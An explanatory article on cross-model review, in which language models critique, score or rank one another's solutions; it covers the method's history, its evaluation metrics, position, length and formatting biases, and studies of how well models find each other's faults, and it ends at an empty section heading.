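# Comparing AI models by having each critique the others' solutions

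## What cross-model review is and what it is used for

In cross-model review, AI models check one another's work. Several large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, solve the same problem. Each then reads the others' solutions and criticises them, scores them or picks a winner. People use these reviews to choose an answer or to rank the models. The model that wrote a solution is its author, and the model that assesses it is the reviewer, though many papers call the reviewer a "judge". A critique is the reviewer's written account of what is right or wrong in a solution, as distinct from a score.

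Suppose a programmer asks models A, B and C for a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A and B write correct code. C's code ignores the word "distinct" and returns the second number from the top of the sorted list. That works on most lists, but for 5, 5, 3 it returns 5 instead of 3. Each model then reviews the other two models' code, so the programmer gets six critiques. A finds C's error with repeated numbers, but B approves C's code. C objects to both A's and B's code because their functions skip the second 5. A and B approve each other's code.

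Every version now has one approval and one objection, so counting votes doesn't help the programmer. But A's critique includes a test case, the list 5, 5, 3. The programmer can settle that dispute in a minute by running the three functions on the list and checking the results against the original request. This doesn't show that A's and B's code is right. Both functions could still crash on an empty list, and a model that forgot about empty lists while writing may well forget about them while reviewing. One function is also far too small a sample to show which model is the better programmer.

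### Choosing an answer and ranking the models

The programmer wants one good answer to one problem. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) uses cross-model review for this purpose on medical questions. Five fairly small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, write out their reasoning and answers, and their reviews of one another's reasoning help determine the final answer. The study compares the result with each model working alone and with a plain majority vote. The vote is the more important comparison because it needs no reviews and so takes less computation.

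The other use is to rank models over many problems. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models this way in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, every model answered all 420, and every model scored all the answers from 1 to 10. A model's peer score is the average score it receives from the other 11, and the models are ranked by peer score. The 12 models made 132 reviews of one another's answers per question, or 55,440 in all, and the researchers repeated the whole exercise under three arrangements. Reviewing took 9.4 hours, compared with about 35 minutes for answering.

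When the aim is to get one answer, a single missed bug can ruin the result. When the aim is to rank models over 420 questions, careless misses that affect all the models equally mostly cancel out, but a small, consistent bias does not. If a reviewer adds half a point to every answer in a chatty style, for example, using more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Other ways of grading

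An answer key is an independent standard of correctness, such as the known answer to a sum, a test that code has to pass, or an error that researchers planted on purpose. Where a good key exists, there is little reason to ask other models instead. Much of what people ask has no key, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post of a public site for comparing chatbots, gives as a motive that open-ended answers are very hard to grade with a program. Keys also become less reliable over time, as Margalit and colleagues point out, because published questions end up in the text that companies train new models on. *CoEval* (2026) addresses a more everyday case, in which someone needs a model for their own task but has no labelled examples to test it on. Its panel, meaning a set of models whose reviews someone combines, consists of three leading models that grade weaker candidates. The candidates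 do not review one another, so the method is closely related to cross-model review but not quite the same.

People can vote instead. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor puts a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer before seeing their names. The site collected about 4,700 usable votes in its first week. Votes record what visitors like, so they are more suitable for judging a travel blog than a drug dose. Expert judgment would be better for the drug dose, but it is expensive, and paying even ordinary raters strains a research budget. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models rank one another and used human raters to check the result, but at €9 an hour the budget covered only nine of the models.

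A cheaper alternative to cross-model review is to have one strong model grade all the work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's preferences matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But on ten maths questions, each posed twice with the answers in swapped order, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tries, which fell to 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 and those error counts are long out of date, but better models do not by themselves remove a weakness of using a single grader, which is that its tastes and blind spots affect every score. If the grader is also one of the models being compared, it is grading its own work. Cross-model review spreads the grading across several models, which helps to the extent that they have different faults.

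### From single graders to councils and code review

The practice of letting one model grade others spread in the spring of 2023. In March the Vicuna Team (2023), a group of university researchers, released a chatbot and advertised it as reaching 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a figure based on GPT-4's scores for answers to 80 questions. The team described the method as "not yet a rigorous approach" and noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and maths. Zheng and colleagues, who included several members of the Vicuna Team, published their study in June.

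A month later, Li, Patel and Du (2023) introduced peer ranking in *PRD*, taking the idea from classrooms where students mark each other's work. They had a group of models, including GPT-4 and Claude, compare one another's answers to the Vicuna questions, and gave more weight to reviewers whose own answers did well. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues introduced the term "council". They had 20 models from eight organisations write, answer and judge 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people. They chose this subject because such dilemmas can have several good answers, which makes them poorly suited to a single grader.

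The idea reached a wider public in late 2025 through Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla. According to a VentureBeat description reprinted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, Karpathy wanted to read a book with several AIs, so he built a program called LLM Council over a weekend, with AI writing most of the code. The program sends a question to several models, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models review and rank each other's answers, and a "chairman" model then writes the final response. Karpathy reported that models often ranked another model's answer above their own. The council tended to put GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, but Karpathy disagreed. Commentary on a book has no answer key, so the exercise can't show whether he or the council was right.

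Companies soon adopted the name, but not always the review step. According to Thomson Reuters, Perplexity's Model Council of February 2026 sends a query to Claude, GPT and Gemini, and a fourth model merges the answers. Microsoft's feature of the same name gives a question to a GPT research agent and a Claude research agent, keeps both reports in full and adds a summary. Neither description mentions the models criticising each other.

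Some programming tools have one company's model review the work of another's. On 30 March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that runs its coding agent, Codex, inside Claude Code, the coding tool of its competitor Anthropic. *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code* describes an ordinary review, a more sceptical "adversarial" review, and an option to hand the whole task to Codex. Daniel Vaughan's *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) also mentions an experimental gate that requires a review before work can continue. A week later GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, which had GPT-5.4 check a Claude model's plans, code and tests. GitHub argued that a model checking its own work has the same blind spots as when it produced the work, because its training is the same. In one example, the reviewer found a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which dropped three of four search categories from every query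 without an error message. In May GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT's work.

Review in these tools goes one way: one model writes, another reviews, and the first revises. The tools don't rank the models, and the critique matters more than any score. By September 2026 the practice was being taught at UT Austin. *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, tells students to give the reviewer a record of the change and read-only access to the code. The model that wrote the code must answer every finding, either by fixing the fault or by citing evidence against it. If the two models still disagree about a serious fault after the permitted number of rounds, a person decides.

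### The measures

Nearly every study of the method reports the same few numbers, and the round with A, B and C is enough to explain most of them.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's objections that are correct. The six critiques contained three objections, and only A's was right, so precision was one third. Recall is the share of the faults present that reviewers catch. Two reviewers checked C's solution and one caught its bug, so recall was one half. A reviewer can raise recall at the expense of precision by objecting to everything, or raise precision at the expense of recall by objecting only to glaring errors. F1 therefore combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high, and here it is 0.4.

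The false alarm rate is the share of reviews of correct solutions in which the reviewer claims to find a fault. A's and B's correct functions received four reviews in total, and the reviewer objected in two of those reviews, so the rate was 50%.

Logs from ordinary work can be used to estimate precision but not recall, because nobody knows how many bugs every model missed. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) examined five weeks of logs in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed code as a second model. About one in four of their findings was wrong, so precision was roughly 75%, though this figure depends on Claude's judgment of which findings were correct. Of 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed. To measure recall, researchers need code with known faults, which they often plant themselves.

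The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is a correlation, which is 1 when the rankings have the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Li and colleagues had human raters rank five models, and the order was GPT-4, Claude, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, PaLM-2. GPT-4, grading alone, swapped Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Spearman's correlation for n models is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Two models moved one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that flipped, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine of the ten pairs kept their order and one flipped, which gives (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. In a ranking of only three models, the same swap would lower Spearman's correlation to 0.5. Some studies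 instead use Pearson's correlation, which compares the models' scores rather than their ranks.

A rise from 50% to 57% is a gain of seven percentage points but a relative increase of 14%, which sounds twice as large. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) gives both figures for one result. Microsoft's research agent, with a feature called Critique, beat the best earlier system on a test of research reports by 7.0 points, or 13.88%, which puts the earlier system's score at about 50. GitHub's figures for Rubber Duck are harder to interpret. The reviewed model scored "3.8% higher" on difficult problems, which could mean percentage points or a relative increase. GitHub also writes that the reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between a cheaper Claude model and a stronger one, but doesn't give the size of the gap.

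### What the method depends on

Whether the six critiques are more useful to the programmer than another look at the code depends on three things. The first is whether the reviewer can find the fault. B had C's whole function in front of it and missed the repeated numbers. The second is whether the reviewer judges the solution fairly, whoever wrote it and however confident the text sounds. C marked down two correct functions for differing from its own. The third is whether several reviewers provide more information than one. If B had misread the request in the same way as C, two of the three models would have agreed on the wrong function, and a vote would have chosen it.

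## Setting up a round: what the reviewer is shown and asked

Whoever runs the round must first decide what the authors get, what the reviewers see and what question the reviewers answer. Some of these choices can change which model wins even if the solutions stay the same.

### What authors and reviewers get

All the models being compared should answer with the same prompt, tools and limits. Otherwise the ranking partly reflects which model had the better search engine. *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of 12 models from January 2026 in which every model had a limit of 200 words and none used its own web browsing. One outside search service supplied material to all 12, and only for questions on current events. Reviewers had no web access, so that they would judge the answer and not what they found while grading, but this also meant they couldn't check claims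 about last week's news. Current events had the lowest scores and the widest disagreement between reviewers. The researchers suspect conflicting search results or invented facts in the answers, but the reviewers' inability to look anything up may have added to the disagreement.

Each model wrote one answer per question, which takes the least compute, and over 420 questions good and bad luck mostly even out. On a single hard problem, several attempts per author raise the chance that at least one is right, but then a reviewer has to pick it out, and attempts by the same model are hard to tell apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this in a pilot with 24 prompts. The reviewer picked the best of four answers from one model 27.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The pilot was tiny, and GPT-5.2 decided which answer counted as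 best.

The organiser replaces the models' names with neutral labels such as "Response 1", because a visible name can change the score. The organiser also has to check the text of each solution, since a model may introduce itself or sign a code comment. The solutions should be shuffled again for each reviewer and each problem. Margalit and colleagues ran the whole review three times: once with shuffled answers and visible names, once with a fixed order and hidden names, and once with shuffled answers and hidden names. They based the ranking on the third run and used the other two to measure how much names and order had each shifted the scores.

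The reviewer should work in a new conversation that doesn't contain its own attempt at the problem. If the attempt is there, the reviewer can compare the rival solution with it and object to every difference, as C did when it marked down two correct functions. A new conversation makes C read the request again, though it doesn't remove the misunderstanding that led to C's mistake.

The reviewer needs to see the request to judge whether the code is correct. The word "distinct" appeared only in the programmer's instructions, so a reviewer who saw just C's code could not have known that returning the second 5 was wrong. The reviewer should not see other models' reviews, at least in the first pass. Models often defer to a view that others have already stated, so six critiques by reviewers who have read one another's work don't count as six independent opinions.

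### Scores, pairs and lists

The reviewer can score one solution, choose between two, or rank a whole list. Suppose six models each solve 50 problems once, which takes 300 calls, and each model reviews only the other five models' solutions. The table shows how many calls the reviews need. It also shows how many times a reviewer reads a solution, because providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

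| Form of question | Calls per reviewer and problem | Calls in total | Solutions read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one solution | 5 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Choose between two, one order | 10 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Choose between two, both orders | 20 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Rank all five, one order | 1 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Rank all five, seven orders | 7 | 2,100 | 10,500 |

Pairs become expensive quickly. With 12 models instead of six, scoring takes 6,600 calls, but comparing every pair in a single order takes 33,000.

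With scoring, the organiser can average results over problems and can see when all the solutions are bad. Its main weakness is that the scores bunch together. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. When it scored answers of similar quality to the same prompt, about 67% of pairs tied. Compared with choosing at random, picking the highest-scored of four answers, with ties broken at random, gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. To try to prevent bunching, Margalit and colleagues told reviewers to avoid clustering at 7 and 8 and to use at least three different scores when there were three or more answers of differing quality.

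Order effects also occur when a reviewer scores a single solution. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats a scoring guide as a multiple-choice question, with the possible scores as the options. In tests on six models, the order of the scores in the prompt and the order of the criteria both affected which score the reviewer chose. Sometimes the top-ranked answer changed while agreement with human scores stayed almost the same.

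Having to choose between two solutions makes the reviewer separate ones it would have scored equally. Landesberg found that this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs. When the scores had tied but one answer was better, GPT-5 nearly always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. But pairwise choice did worse than scoring when Landesberg compared all the pairs among four answers and kept a strict account of the text used, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5. Pairwise choice also doesn't show whether either solution is any good, since one wins even if both crash on an empty list.

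Ranking a list needs the fewest calls and shows the reviewer all the alternatives at once, but the order in which they appear can affect the result more. In preliminary tests for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), two open models ranked texts written at five levels of humour. The Llama model put the first text it saw in last place 39% of the time and the Qwen model 67% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. In another setting, where texts had to be both humorous and persuasive, the Qwen model put the first text last only 4% of the time, so the bias doesn't always run in the same direction.

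Showing a reviewer the same answers in several shuffled orders and combining its verdicts can make it more accurate. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. It was right 86.0% of the time with one fixed order and 91.3% with verdicts combined over seven orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 86.3% to 89.7%. Asking again in the same order brought no stable gain, so the improvement came from the shuffling and not merely from more calls. The seven-order results average three runs, or 21 calls per question, but in a test with GPT-5.4, three orders gave most of the gain.

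Giving each reviewer fewer answers to rank also reduces the work. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generations ranked one another's answers and their own, unnamed and shuffled. The combined ranking matched human preferences about as well when each model ranked three answers instead of six. This halves the reading, though the number of calls stays the same.

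### Asking for faults and evidence

Any of these questions can come with a request for reasons, which are often more useful than the verdict. If a reviewer writes only that A's function is better than C's, the programmer can do little except ask for another opinion. If the reviewer gives a test case, as A's critique does, the programmer can check the claim directly. Specific claims also make bad reviews easier to spot. Anyone who checks the request can see that C's complaint about the others skipping the second 5 is unfounded, but a vote without reasons would have hidden C's mistake.

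Margalit and colleagues asked reviewers to support each score with a reason of 8 to 20 words that cited a specific strength or flaw, and to add labels from a fixed list, such as "incorrect" or "evasive". A reviewer can name a fault in twenty words but can seldom demonstrate it. Huang and colleagues asked for a score, a short reason and three yes-or-no judgments on whether each answer contained a major factual error, invented details, and showed appropriate caution. Someone who knows the facts can mark the first two judgments right or wrong, which is hard to do with a score of 74.

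When the solutions are code, it helps to ask the reviewer where the fault is, which input triggers it, and which part of the task it violates. The reviewer should also be allowed to answer "no fault found", because a reviewer required to find a fault may invent one.

### The position effect

The position effect is a change in the verdict caused by the order in which solutions appear. The usual test is to show each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. In September 2026, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues ran this test in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The winner changed in 55.4% of the 4,656 pairs that the reviewers judged in both orders.

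A reversal rate of 55.4% is more than random error can produce. Suppose a reviewer is inconsistent but unaffected by order, and picks solution X over solution Y with probability p each time it sees them. The winner changes if it picks X and then Y, or Y and then X, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A fairly steady reviewer with p = 0.9 reverses itself 18% of the time, and the rate peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. A mixture of easy and hard pairs can't exceed 50% either, because no single pair's expected rate does. With thousands of pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation for the other 5.4 points.

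Suppose instead that a reviewer ignores the content and picks the first solution with probability q. Its winner changes between the two orders whenever it picks the same slot twice, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². This is never below 50%, and it reaches 100% for a reviewer that always picks the first slot. Gemma changed its winner in 78.8% of pairs, which fits a q of about 0.88, and Yi's 53.4% fits about 0.63. The formula gives the same rate for an equally strong preference for the second slot, so the raw choices are needed to identify which slot is preferred. Across the panel, reviewers picked the first answer 77.8% of the time. Llama and Qwen, at 47.3% and 42.1%, were below the 50% minimum, so their rates could come from noise, a milder position effect or both.

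Newer and larger models are much less likely to reverse their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports tests of 17 reviewers, run in March and April 2026, on answer pairs from two benchmarks. MT-Bench uses the general questions from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, and JudgeBench is a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The average reversal rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 4% on both, while GPT-5.4 reversed 11.4% of the time on MT-Bench and 10.5% on JudgeBench. The small Qwen 3 8B reached 36.7% on JudgeBench. The researchers had turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the same models might score differently in normal use.

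These rates are not directly comparable with the 55.4%, because the pairs were different. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which tested six small models on the readability of texts and the quality of essays, found that reversals happen mostly when the two texts are close in quality. A low average rate on mixed pairs can therefore hide a much higher rate on the close pairs that decide a ranking. This matters for cross-model review because people tend to put models of similar strength into a panel.

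The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. In *BayesJudge* (October 2026), which included comparisons of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent verdicts. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second, by 273 to 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An organiser therefore can't measure a model's bias once and apply the same correction everywhere.

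Position also affects scores when the reviewer sees a whole list. Margalit and colleagues found that being shown first raised an answer's score by 0.39 points on their 10-point scale, while being shown ninth lowered it by 0.12. GPT-5.2 averaged 8.64 on questions that other models had written and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 8.34. That gap of 0.30 is smaller than the advantage of being first, so always showing Gemini first could have reversed their ranking. Shuffling gives the advantage to a different model each time, which works well over 420 questions but doesn't help someone who has only one, because the answer shown first still benefits.

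### What running both orders repairs and discards

For a single pair, the remedy for position bias is to show the reviewer the two solutions in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie. A reviewer that always picks the first solution therefore produces only ties.

*AgentLens* (2026), which compares records of coding agents at work, does the same with graded preferences. If a reviewer prefers A by 3 points when A comes first, and B by 1 point when B comes first, the stable preference for A is half the difference, 1 point, and the advantage of coming first is half the sum, 2 points. In two such checks in July 2026, the order mattered less than the difference between the agents.

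The tie rule also discards information. A reviewer may have good reasons to prefer A but be swayed by order in one of the two runs, and its preference is then recorded as a tie. In *WARP* (August 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties in 46% of comparisons. The remaining verdicts were more dependable, in that the study's five reviewers agreed with one another 85% to 100% of the time when they picked a winner.

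*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the effect of running both orders on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o and from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the marking counts every tie as an error. When a tie occurs because the verdict reversed with the order, an organiser can treat it as a warning and have that pair checked by a test or a person.

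A more detailed prompt produces fewer ties. On MT-Bench, Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 compare each pair of answers in both orders. With a bare request for a verdict, 32.8% of comparisons ended in a tie. When the prompt required step-by-step reasoning and a score on each of five criteria, ties fell to 12.5% and agreement with human preferences rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order is no substitute for swapping them, because a reviewer that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it saw the same prompt, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it had the strongest position effect of the 21 models they checked for it.

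Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments, so *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested a way to run the second order only where needed. It trained a simple predictor on the internal numerical state of four models as they judged a pair in one order. The predictor identified which verdicts would reverse better than a baseline that didn't use the internal state. The method requires access to that state, which customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't have.

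### Length and formatting

Reviewers may also favor long or neatly laid out solutions. The results of two 2026 studies on length seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues calculated how strongly the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers correlated with the verdict. For all 21 models the correlation was below 0.011, or practically nothing. Soumik had a model pad 50 answers to almost three times their length without adding facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, a clear preference for padding. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12.

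Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both studies, with a correlation of 0.0025 in one and a strong preference for length in the other. The results probably differ because ordinary answers vary in many ways at once, which can hide a preference for length, whereas Soumik's pairs were built to differ in little else. His test is the better evidence on whether padding can decide the choice between two similar answers. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding and may have used a style that Gemini models favour. All five models did favour length when it was useful, choosing a complete answer over a cut-off version of it at least 88% of the time.

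Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik showed the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's preference to +0.49. To check whether Markdown is simply easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise figure, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025.

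An organiser can limit these effects in advance by setting a word limit and converting all the solutions to the same plain format. The alternative is to correct for them afterwards. *OSCAR* (2026) fits a statistical model to the verdicts, in which the probability that the solution in the first slot wins is

σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + position + length + family).

Here s₁ and s₂ are the underlying strengths of the two authors, γ is how sharply this reviewer responds to differences in strength, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The position term captures the reviewer's preference for one slot. The length term is zero when the solutions are equally long and changes sign when they swap places, and the family term marks a solution by a model related to the reviewer. After accounting for these influences, the model ranks the authors by s alone. If the better author's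 solutions are longer because they are more complete, the length term may overcorrect and remove some of the credit that author deserves.

### What hidden names leave visible

The preference for Markdown also shows why removing names doesn't make a solution anonymous. If one model puts headings on everything and another writes in paragraphs, a reviewer can tell them apart without names. Converting all solutions to the same format removes that clue, but word choice, sentence length and how the argument is organized still differ.

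Awuni and colleagues measured how much information about authorship remains when names are removed. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, given the text before it. The reviewer typically assigned a probability of about 50% per token to text by a related model and about 25% to text by an unrelated one. This shows that the text alone contains enough information to affect the reviewer differently depending on who wrote it, but not that the reviewer recognised the author. Margalit and colleagues instructed their reviewers not to guess at authorship, but a related model's wording would still be familiar to them.

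A more drastic option is to have one model rewrite every solution in the same style. This would hide authorship better, but the rewriter could fix or introduce mistakes, so reviewers would also be grading the rewriter's work.

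## How well one model finds the faults in another's solution

In the round with A, B and C, B passed C's faulty function, and C rejected two correct ones. A programmer who relied on these two reviews would ship a bug and waste time rewriting code that worked.

### Verifier gain

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all the author's solutions that are right. This is closer to what the programmer wants to know, which is how much better the solutions are once the reviewer has rejected some.

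Suppose an author attempts 100 problems and gets 60 right. One reviewer accepts 54 of the right solutions and 16 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 it accepts, 77.1% are right, a gain of 17.1 points over the author's 60%. A second reviewer accepts the same 54 right solutions but 28 wrong ones. Of the 82 it accepts, 65.9% are right, so the gain is only 5.9 points. A reviewer that tossed a coin would accept about 30 right and 20 wrong solutions. About 60% of those would be right, so the gain would be about zero.

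In general, if the author is right with probability a, and the reviewer accepts right solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the gain is

at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a.

The gain therefore depends on the author as well as the reviewer. If the first reviewer above (t = 0.9, f = 0.4) reviewed solutions from an author who got 95 of 100 problems right, its gain would fall to 2.7 points, because even a perfect reviewer could add only five points.

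The measure also ignores right solutions that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that accepted 20 right solutions and no wrong ones would have the maximum gain of 40 points, even if it rejected 40 other right solutions. That is acceptable when the author can easily try again until the reviewer accepts a solution, which is the use Lu and colleagues had in mind. They tested this on every pairing of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the gain from a single round of reviews predicted the actual improvement well. More attempts don't help with a problem the author can never solve, since they only give the reviewer more chances to accept a wrong answer. When each model submits just one solution, as in most cross-model review, the author can't make up for a rejected right solution with another attempt.

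The gain can be small when current models review hard code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code written by all ten. Each reviewer judged 2,180 programs. For each author, 109 had failed hidden tests and 109 had passed, matched by request. The reviewers could write and run tests. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. For every reviewer, the acceptance rate for right programs was at most 15 percentage points higher than for wrong ones. If half the programs are right and a reviewer accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, 54.3% of the programs it accepts are right, a gain of 4.3 points.

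These faults were harder to find than most, because the models that wrote the programs had already tested them and submitted them as finished. Ordinary review is similar, since people hand reviewers work that its author believes is finished. Models also wrote the requests from the hidden tests, so some requests may have left out details that the tests required.

### Reviewing itself, a relative or a stranger

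Lu and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether it matters which model wrote the solution. In November 2025 they compared 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. Sixteen were base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The nine benchmarks covered Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, two levels of school maths, common sense, and questions on science and social science. Each reviewing model received a problem and a solution, reasoned step by step, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

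For the 21 models with later training, the researchers sorted the reviews into three groups: self-review, review of other models in the same family, and review of models in other families. Self-review had the smallest gains and cross-family review the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems gave more accurate verdicts overall. But they were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The strongest families, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from self-review.

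Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already done most of the checking by the time they give an answer. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen 3's and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. If a mistake remains, the model has already missed it once and will probably miss it again. But these phrases may be a habit of speech rather than a sign of real checking, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

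One study compared Qwen base models with versions that had gone through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length. The training raised Qwen 3 models' solving scores by 35.4 points on average, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers. After training, they gained less from reviewing their own solutions and more from reviewing those of other model families.

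Part of this pattern arises because a strong model makes few mistakes, which leaves little to fix when it reviews its own solutions. Many of the models it reviews from other families are small and weak, so there is far more room to improve. The rate at which reviewers accept wrong solutions isn't limited in this way, and it also rose in self-review. But a strong model's few mistakes tend to be on the hardest problems, where any reviewer would struggle.

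A better test of kinship is whether the gain changes gradually with how similar two models are. For 12 models, Lu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close two models' lists were on the same problems. In the 108 pairings across families, reviewers accepted wrong solutions more often and gains were smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure of similarity, based on how probable the reviewer found the author's text, gave the same result for cross-family pairs. The models' strength may again explain part of this result, since two models that both get most problems right will write similar solutions.

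The family labels are also imprecise. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 come from the same developer, Alibaba, but count as different families. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on its own model's output. Some "cross-family" reviews were therefore between closely related models, so the advantage of an unrelated reviewer may be larger than the averages show.

Reviews gained most on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles, and least on questions of fact. Checking a finished Sudoku takes far less work than solving one, because the reviewer only has to look for repeated digits. But a reviewer that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question can do little more than judge whether the solution sounds right.

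### Song's planted errors

The verdicts in Lu and colleagues' study were only "correct" or "incorrect", so they don't show whether two reviewers notice different faults in the same work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) examines this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, then planted five errors in each, such as false facts, contradictions and missing functions. The 30 artifacts therefore contained 150 known errors.

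Song compared ten ways of reviewing the artifacts and ran each three times per artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. In four of the ten, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the conversation where it wrote the work or in a new one. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did the review, with or without the original request.

In single reviews, GPT-5.4 with the request had an F1 of 32.3%, and Claude in a new session without the request had 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Flash had 24.0%. These scores are all low, partly because Song counted any complaint that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, even if it described a real fault that Claude had made by accident.

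A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two Claude reviews did. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, given the same prompt, found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons).

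However, a single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have done better only because it included the better reviewer. To check this, Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The 95% confidence interval for that lead of 4.1 percentage points runs from −2.1 to 10.3, so mixing the models may have added nothing.

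The 56.7% figure was also the best of the mixed combinations. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude runs found 30.0% to 42.7%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer to the best pair raised the total by only 1.3 percentage points. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the errors, when about 54 would be expected if their misses were unrelated, so some errors were hard for both.

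### Code, documents and the missing request

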